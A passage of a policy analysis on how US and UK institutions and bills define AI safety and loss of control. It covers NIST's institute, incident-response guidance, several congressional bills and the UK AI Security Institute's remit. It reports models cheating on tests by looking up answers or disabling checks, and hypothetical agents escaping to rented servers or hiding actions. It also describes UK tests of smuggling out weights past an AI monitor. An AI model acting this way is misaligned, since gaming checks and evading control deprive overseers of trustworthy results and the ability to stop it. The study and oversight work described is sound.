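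This is useful evidence about misuse, but it would not show whether a model might start an attack that nobody had ordered. The same is true of tests on models whose safeguards the developer has removed. In announcing new testing agreements in May, NIST (2026) said that developers frequently supply such models. These models are useful for measuring how much help an attacker could get, but less useful for predicting how the finished product will behave on its own.

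#### Cheating as a problem of measurement

The institute's research on cheating by models came closer to alignment. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the institute, described a tool that searches past evaluation records for cases where a model passed a test by exploiting a loophole. In hacking tests, some models looked up the answers online, and others crashed the target server with a crude attack instead of exploiting a particular flaw, as the task required. In coding tests, models switched off the checks that their code was supposed to pass.

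On the institute's own cyber test, at least 4.8% of the records contained a success that came from cheating. On two public tests, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, the rate for each type of cheating was 0.3% or lower. The search may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

The boat in CoastRunners had the same fault, since it collected points without racing. Hamin and Edelman nonetheless treat cheating as a threat to the validity of a test. If a model finds the answer online, its score is a poor measure of its skill, and a more obedient model may look worse. NIST calls models' willingness to violate the spirit of instructions "a separate and important issue" in its background page for the research, but does not pursue it. The page does mention researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who gave models impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated in most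 cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

A researcher at the old safety institute could have run the same search and presented it as a study of misalignment. The charter may not explain the different framing, because anyone who designs tests wants valid scores. But the search shows how work relevant to alignment can continue at a body with no mandate for it.

#### The first guidance on control

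The institute published its first guidance specifically about control, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), 16 months after Lutnick's charter. The document, written with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, recommends ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.

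It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The definition therefore excludes cases where a hacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, and so separates loss of control from misuse quite cleanly.

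The definition is otherwise very broad. It has no computing threshold, closed list of harms or minimum number of deaths, and the only limit on severity is the word "significant". It covers incidents during development and evaluation, whether or not they affect outsiders. The hypothetical agent that ran on rented servers for nine days would qualify, and the real coding system that wiped a production database very likely would too. The harm need not involve hacking, and the document's examples include unauthorised payments and the movement of physical machinery. The document also defines a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

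Organisations should limit each agent's access to what its task requires, especially its access to channels it could use to copy model weights. They should expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses often, and be able to stop an agent quickly. After an incident, they should keep the evidence, check their containment before restarting the agent, and notify the government.

The broadest American definition of loss of control is in a document that creates no duties, while the state laws that impose fines require most losses of control to be reported only if someone is killed or injured.

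Hugging Face had disclosed the breach of its systems three months earlier, which probably explains the focus on training and evaluation. The wider project was already under way. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May, traces it to a passage in the AI Action Plan about responding to AI failures. More than 400 people attended the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and the resulting report covers misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. The charter's tasks stayed the same throughout, so a change of definition cannot explain why control became a subject for guidance in 2026.

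The institute's next publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), returned to the subject of misuse. It invites comments until February 2027 on how to measure uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person at a task such as making a weapon.

### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented that month's executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the news intensified a similar debate across Washington.

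Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter asking the White House to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the institute's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The institute still published some work after the reported halt. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as having "stopped publishing its research", but by then the institute had released its three latest assessments of Chinese models and its guidance on incidents. The assessment of GLM-5.2 must postdate the reported halt, because Z.ai released that model on June 16. None of the later items is an assessment devoted to an American model, which suggests that officials mainly wanted to keep findings about American models private.

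The institute had little basis for resisting, because its charter requires evaluations but not their publication. The AI Action Plan calls for public evaluations of Chinese models, "as appropriate", and these are the ones that continued. This is modest evidence that written instructions matter even when politicians intervene, although reports showing Chinese models lagging behind American ones also suit the administration.

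### Directors and the White House

The institute lost two directors in 2026. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), which cites Reuters. In November the institute still had no permanent leader.

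Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the institute about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the institute's leaders closer to those making AI decisions.

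In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff were already answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The charter calls for the institute to coordinate with Kratsios's office but does not put it under that office's direction.

The White House official's argument has some merit. According to Transformer, the government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The institute seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but the results apparently had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. Staff who work closer to the president might have more influence, but they would also find it harder to publish or defend a result that the president's advisers disliked.

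### A budget that did not follow the name

Congress gave the institute $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the safety institute's operating budget at about $15 million. The difference comes from a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which supports technology projects in federal agencies. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, adding about $5 million a year.

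The appropriation stayed the same after Lutnick removed safety from the charter in 2025, which suggests that definitions do not direct money in any simple way.

The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 is better evidence of a connection. The request is for $27 million, of which $16 million would pay for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. All of these tasks are in the charter, and none is specifically about control.

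IFP estimates that the institute would need $26 million a year for a basic version of its work and $84 million for all its tasks under the Action Plan. IFP based these figures on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at comparable bodies, including the UK institute. According to Transformer, the UK institute has almost six times the American institute's funding and more than three times its staff.

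IFP thinks that an institute with $26 million could not take part in the DARPA research programme that the Action Plan proposed, but that one with $84 million could contribute a small team. With $15 million, the institute may therefore have too few staff to do control research, even if its charter allows it. Taking part would cost little, since IFP estimates that all the work of bringing AI experts into government, including the DARPA work, would cost $3.5 million a year.

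### What a statute would fix

No statute lists the institute's current responsibilities, so Lutnick could rewrite them in a press statement. Obernolte's H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the institute in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation but less than the president's request or IFP's minimum. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. Obernolte himself thinks the institute needs "closer to $100 million a year". FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because the exact need was not yet known. Transformer's explanation is that a procedural rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Kratsios agreed at the July hearing that the institute could use more money,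 not least because people who can test frontier models earn far more in industry.

Under Obernolte's bill, a future administration could not abolish the institute or discard its main duties without going back to Congress. That stability might also help the institute recruit staff. But it would mostly keep doing what it does now, and companies could still refuse its tests or ignore its findings. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST and give it more authority.

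The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill from the Democratic representative Ted Lieu, could restore the older meaning of the institute's work by statute. The institute's purpose would be to advance the measurement of AI "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety", and it would have to support research on risks "across several timescales, including demonstrable safety risks". The present charter focuses on demonstrable risks, while the bill includes them as only one part of the subject. The bill's definition of red teaming also includes the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which would easily cover misalignment.

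Lieu's bill is weaker on money and power. It would authorise only $10 million for fiscal 2027, and its provisions on the institute would expire after six years. Government agencies could not regulate a company using information it had shared with the institute. Staff could report breaches of scientific integrity rules anonymously, which might help if officials suppressed a finding for political reasons, but the bill does not require the institute to publish its evaluations. The bill would not necessarily protect the institute's leadership either, because the president appoints the director of NIST, who would run the institute or choose someone else to do so.

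Obernolte and the Democratic representative Lori Trahan have drafted a third proposal, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the institute and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The institute would license and oversee the independent organisations that audit frontier developers. These developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. As of July 2026, the two representatives had not introduced the draft and were trying to pass parts of it as separate bills.

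## Bills in Congress that would set a national definition

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would create a national definition of catastrophic risk from AI and override state laws on the same subject. One of two earlier Senate bills covered only weapons and cyber risks. The other defines loss of control so broadly that almost any malfunction might qualify. Congress has passed none of the three.

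### Five risks and no others

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, in December 2024. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee risks from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but not loss of control.

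Romney's bill barred the office from requiring tests for any risk other than the five it listed, and the office's mandatory red-teaming standards could address only those five. Like Lieu's bill, it defines red-teaming to include the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but Romney's covers only behaviours related to the five risks.

Some losses of control, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers unasked, would still have counted as cyber risks. But for the chemistry model that hides its actions and ignores orders to stop, the office could have required tests of whether it helped people make poisons, but probably not of whether it obeyed. The bill also measured risk against a person's ability to create a threat without the model. That baseline works for misuse but offers no obvious way to score a model acting on its own.

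The bill was strict about the five risks it covered. Developers would have had to evaluate each model before release, send the office their results, and report on their red-teaming and cybersecurity. The office could take 90 days to review a model and could prohibit its release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could face 10 years in prison. The bill authorised $50 million for the office, while the US institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026.

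### Loss of control as almost any deviation

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took the opposite approach in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- acts against its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without permission
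- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

The item on goals describes misalignment without using the word. The boat-racing agent would qualify because it pursued points instead of victory, even though it threatened nobody. The more natural reading of the list is that each item stands alone, though a developer might argue that "otherwise" makes harm to humanity a condition of every item. If each item does stand alone, the definition is broader than the one in the US institute's guidance, which requires an agent's actions to be "significant".

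The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as an AI system's efforts to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its capabilities. Unlike SB 53, it does not exempt deception that a developer's own evaluation brings out. This makes sense because the bill is meant to produce this kind of evidence.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control and scheming, as well as threats to infrastructure, civil liberties and jobs. This definition is loose, but the bill uses it for testing, so testers could concentrate on the behaviours that worried them most. It would work poorly for incident reporting, because a large developer might have to file thousands of reports a day.

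| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | A new office in the Commerce Department | The Energy Department |
| Loss of control | Not listed | Defined in seven ways, with scheming as a separate term |
| What developers submit | Evaluation results, and reports on red-teaming and cybersecurity | Code, training data, model weights and other details, on request |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, if safeguards against the five risks are insufficient | Only if the developer does not cooperate |
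| Money authorised | $50 million | None |

A developer that cooperated with the Energy Department could therefore release a model that had schemed in every test. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nonetheless calls the programme a "de facto regulatory scheme", because developers that withhold information would face fines of at least $1 million a day. It also predicts that active regulation will follow. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, and its options for managing superintelligence could include nationalisation. The department would also have to pay for classified tests of the most advanced models out of its existing budget.

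### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call express preemption. A federal AI law that does this has to define its subject twice, once to set what companies must do and once to set what states may no longer require, and the two definitions can differ.

If Congress adopted Romney's five risks and barred state rules only on those risks, California could still require reports of loss of control. If Congress instead barred all state rules on "AI safety", California's requirement would end and no federal requirement would replace it.

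The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have put a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said this would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, a law that is not mainly about catastrophes. The office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

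The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a narrower ban. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, related outside audits, or incident reporting. California's training-data law would probably survive. States could still regulate companies that use AI, so they could penalise an employer whose model discriminates against women. They could also protect minors and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. Unlike the June draft's ban, this one has no expiry date.

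The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban would cover existing state duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the three state frontier laws as the clause's targets, so the sponsors very likely intend it to. But a court would interpret the statute itself and might give the summary little weight.

### A Californian duty under the FRONTIER Act

California requires frontier developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If the ban applies to existing laws, it would end this duty, because it expressly covers reports of "loss of control over a deployed model".

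The federal replacement is stronger for frontier models. Developers would have to report any loss of control of such a model, whether or not it hurt anyone, within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The report would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and state attorneys general could choose to receive copies. Developers would also have to report theft of model weights even if it isn't known to have hurt anyone, which California does not require.

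However, the FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". California's law filters out minor cases by requiring an injury, but the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so which cases developers must report would depend on how the phrase is read. They might have to report nearly every malfunction under Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, but would report almost nothing under the International AI Safety Report's. Trahan's office describes the under secretary's power to make rules as "narrow", and the bill does not assign the task of defining the phrase.

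The replacement also covers fewer models than the ban. Federal reporting duties start at 10^26 training operations, but the ban protects developers of AI models of any size.

| Loss of control | California's duty now | Federal duty under the FRONTIER Act | Could a state require a report under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^26 operations, someone hurt | Report | Report | No, but a federal duty applies |
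| Model above 10^26 operations, nobody hurt | Usually no report | Report | No, but a federal duty applies |
| Model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | No report | No report | Probably not |

The last row describes the hypothetical agent that ran on rented servers for nine days. No state law now requires its developer to report the escape, and the FRONTIER Act would probably prevent a state from passing one. The agent escaped during a trial, so its model was arguably not "deployed", but the Act's ban on state reporting requirements also covers other events in development or testing that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm. The under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so a federal official who wanted to require such a report would need Congress to change the law.

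As drafted, the bill could also end the state duties months before the federal ones began. It gives the ban no separate start date, so the ban would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. The under secretary would then have up to 180 days to set up the reporting system, and developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks.

The new text is also less specific about those frameworks. California requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. Roll Call reports that the June draft had a similar requirement, but the FRONTIER Act's list of what frameworks must contain omits it. Frameworks would still have to address catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading control, and the under secretary could restore the explicit requirement by regulation.

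In other respects the bill goes further than any of the three state laws. The largest developers would need a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could accept a real danger of losing control of it if the benefits seemed large enough.

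The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground, so the definition would limit the White House as well as the states.

### The case for one definition and the case against

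Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the main reasons for the June draft. The case for uniformity is weaker for definitions than for other rules, because California, New York and Illinois already use almost the same definitions. A company that operates in all three states mostly has to track different deadlines and audit requirements. A national definition would help more if a fourth state chose a different list of harms or a much lower threshold.

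Trahan's office also argued that the federal government could implement such standards better than states could. This claim is plausible for weapons and cyberattacks, where federal agencies have classified information that states lack. It is less certain for loss of control, because the under secretary's office does not exist yet and the US institute published its first guidance on the subject only in October 2026.

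Critics of the June draft worried about losing state protections. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control over AI, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

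Steinhauser's test is useful for judging the July text. The reporting duty passes for frontier models, provided that officials interpret "loss of control" sensibly, but fails for smaller ones. Congress could fix this by limiting the ban to models that the federal duties cover, or by setting a national minimum that states may exceed. The second option would also let states keep experimenting. The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit closely resembles the one that Illinois enacted, and the bill's ban would prevent states from testing new ideas of this kind.

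The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition to the June draft from business, civil society and labour groups. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### After the November elections

By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that there was almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still negotiating another bill. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, linked the new proposals in Congress to fears that developers were losing control of their models. But Cruz described the senators' bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological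 or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. If that description was complete, the bill would not cover loss of control, the danger that had helped to prompt it. The senators had not yet published the text, so outsiders could not check which harms it listed or whether it would override state laws.

None of the bills appears to have advanced since the elections. Romney's bill expired when the previous Congress ended in January 2025, and he has left the Senate. PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* shows that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was still in the Senate commerce committee in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Both will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

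Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is possible. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, which should help if they revive it. Any such bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

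## The UK institute's move from safety to security

Britain has no general law on frontier AI, so the closest it has to an official definition of AI safety is the remit of a research body. The government founded that body, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and defined safety broadly enough to include both biased software and loss of control. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit. Their announcement did not mention loss of control, but the institute has since expanded its work on that risk.

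### The founding remit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute at the end of the first international AI Safety Summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the launch made an existing taskforce permanent. Sunak said the institute would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", a statement later quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

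The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) turned this promise into four priorities for testing models:

- capabilities that could help malicious people, such as skill at cybercrime, chemistry, biology or disinformation
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to stop it

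The paper set no severity threshold and described the list as likely to grow. It also put security in the institute's scope from the start, alongside safety.

The UK government used a narrower definition of safety for the summit than for its research institute. Its introduction to the event concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and pointed to the OECD and other forums for work on other harms. Both definitions included loss of control. The difference in scope was reasonable, since a two-day meeting has to choose a few subjects, while a research body can add teams.

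### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry). The announcement also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

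All of those examples are forms of misuse. Kyle spoke of protecting people from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", which also assumes a human attacker. Someone who read only the press release could reasonably have concluded that the government had lost interest in models that escape control.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) went further and said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which included bias and systemic discrimination in one of its four priorities. The statement may describe the staff's daily work more accurately, although by early 2024 the institute had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts,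 so it was acting on that part of its remit.

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new name as a sign of a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. The mandate did broaden on crime, which became a research area of its own, but security had been in scope since 2023 and bias was no longer covered.

The timing suggests that diplomacy may have played a part. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration that same week. The United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name about four months later.

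### What happened to loss of control

Loss of control remained in the institute's remit, although the publicity no longer mentioned it. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore such risks. His written statement that day repeated the point and called the institute "critical to this mission".

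The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Announcement, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | A priority | A focus | Dual-use science |
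| Cyberattacks | A priority | A focus | Cyber misuse |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the priorities | A focus, with a new team | Criminal misuse |
| Loss of control | A priority | Not mentioned | Autonomous systems |
| Manipulation | A priority | Not mentioned | Human influence |
| Privacy | A priority | Not mentioned | Not among the six areas |
| Bias and discrimination | A priority | Excluded | Not among the six areas |

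The agenda defines the risk from autonomous systems as misuse "escalating out of control" or systems taking harmful action "without meaningful human oversight". The second half covers a model that causes harm with no criminal directing it. The team studies both whether models can get round the controls on them and how inclined they are to try. The American institute's charter refers only to capabilities, so the British wording fits misalignment better.

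By then the team had built 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. One requires the model to smuggle out model weights while completing a legitimate task, without a second AI model noticing. The team also planned to test whether a model could plant security flaws in a developer's code without human reviewers catching them, which would seriously weaken the developer's control over its models.

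A separate team at the AI Security Institute works on alignment. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes the team's focus as AI systems that autonomously pursue a course of action that could lead to "egregious harm" and are not under human control. The team judged that no known technical safeguard would remain reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and looks for the steps nobody can yet justify. It hopes to turn these gaps into well-defined problems that specialists in existing fields could work on.

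The AI Security Institute continued recruiting into 2026. Its job advertisement *Control Red Team* sought researchers until the end of September. Another advertisement announced a new team to model the risks from AI agents, because models of how people might lose control of AI were "far less developed" than those for cyber, chemical and biological risks. The team will also look for measures that the British government is well placed to take. Alignment, control and autonomy are three of the seven research areas that the institute gives as examples on its website.

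This evidence suggests that the institute's work on loss of control has grown, with no sign of the retreat that the press release seemed to imply. Loss of control began as one of four testing priorities and now occupies several teams, some of which try to fix the problem as well as measure it. The number of teams is an imperfect measure of growth because it doesn't account for how much money or computing power each one gets.

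The word "security" was flexible enough to allow this. In its grant programme for outside researchers, for instance, the institute describes misaligned AI as a source of risk to "our collective security" (AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*).

Ministers excluded bias by name. Staff could read loss of control into a vague phrase about serious risks, but they could hardly do the same with bias after the technology secretary had told Parliament it was not part of their work. Leaving a harm out of a remit may therefore limit work on it much less than explicitly excluding it, at least where staff want to work on it.

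The institute's concern about control became major political news on 30 November 2026. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) sets out its directors' view of where the technology was heading. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports their conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained highly uncertain. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted the G20 to agree a compact on AI when Britain chairs it in 2027.

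### Who looks after bias?

The removal of bias from the institute's remit drew immediate criticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". The government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the institute, and he could not tell whether it still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against the technology.

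Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact feared instead that decisions about training data would pass to the largest internet platforms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which it described as part of a turn towards using frontier AI for defence, where the models' weaknesses could threaten national security.

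Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. His letter names the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. The letter gives no budget or end date for either, so it is little help in judging whether they could replace what the institute had lost.

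The founding paper proposed testing advanced models for bias before and after release. The two programmes in Kyle's letter instead help people who develop remedies and organisations that adopt AI, which is not the same as examining a new frontier model before its release. A company's hiring software might benefit from the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but the general-purpose model underneath it could still reach the market without any public body having checked how it treats women's applications.

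There is still a decent case for the narrower remit. According to the institute's founding paper, only governments can run some national security tests, because these need very sensitive knowledge. A university can measure whether a model rates women lower than men, but it cannot check a model's advice against classified information about weapons. If a public institute has few specialists, it makes sense to give them the work that nobody else can do. Unequal access weakens this argument, because academics usually have to wait until a model is public, whereas the institute often sees it earlier.

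The institute still works on some social harms. Its human influence team studies manipulation and deception, and in June 2026 the institute published a test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when users ask. The agenda's societal resilience area covers risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy. In practice, the remit is narrower than it was under Sunak but wider than the one Kyle announced in Munich.

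### Staff and money

The institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The AI minister put the number of technical experts at over a hundred in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

The announcement of the new name did not include a budget. In July 2026, Transformer put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the American institute's. That implies a UK budget of a little under $60 million a year, or a little under $90 million if Transformer counted the American institute's temporary loan. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Bloomberg calls the UK institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

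The institute does not seem to have lost staff because of the change of definition. If anything, it has moved closer to the centre of government. The AI Security Institute started in the science department and is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. When budgets are tight, ministers may be more willing to keep a body they associate with security, although the institute was already growing before it was renamed.

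### Testing by permission

The institute has no statutory powers. The founding paper stated that it was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Companies share models and information with it voluntarily. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* adds that the institute's guidance is nonbinding and that its test methods differ from those of other institutes, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained about.

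Sunak argued in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but the arrangement he created lets them choose whether to submit their models for testing.

This worked well until the summer of 2026. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month, a US directive ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company suspended access for all its customers because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from the rest, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI.

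On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British testers. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this had never happened with an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review future frontier models.

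Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official whose explanation began "Because they're American companies". The institute's remit had not changed, so its staff could still study deception and self-replication, but only in models they had access to.

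Britain could only lobby. By 12 October the Americans had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presents the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, because Britain relied on "someone else's technology".

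### Plans for a law

Ministers had long resisted a general AI law. Asked by an MP in the Commons whether voluntary commitments were enough, the minister replied that existing rules already applied to AI "at the point of use" and mentioned new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*). Regulation at the point of use can deal with a biased hiring tool or a harmful chatbot, but it is much less help with an agent that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use.

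The Hugging Face breach increased the pressure. In a September letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee chair asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what companies had to report. In October, Narayan promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks and cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said that success would depend on which organisations the rules covered and how they defined "frontier" and "incidents".

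The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with the details left to secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the new clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

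If the final rules cover near misses, a developer might have to report the hypothetical agent that ran on rented servers for nine days, even though it hurt nobody. That would go further than the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But a bill about cyber security may define an incident as an attack on computer systems, which would probably exclude the chemistry model that hides its actions from its supervisors. Powers to inspect companies abroad would also be hard to use against an American company if the US government objected.

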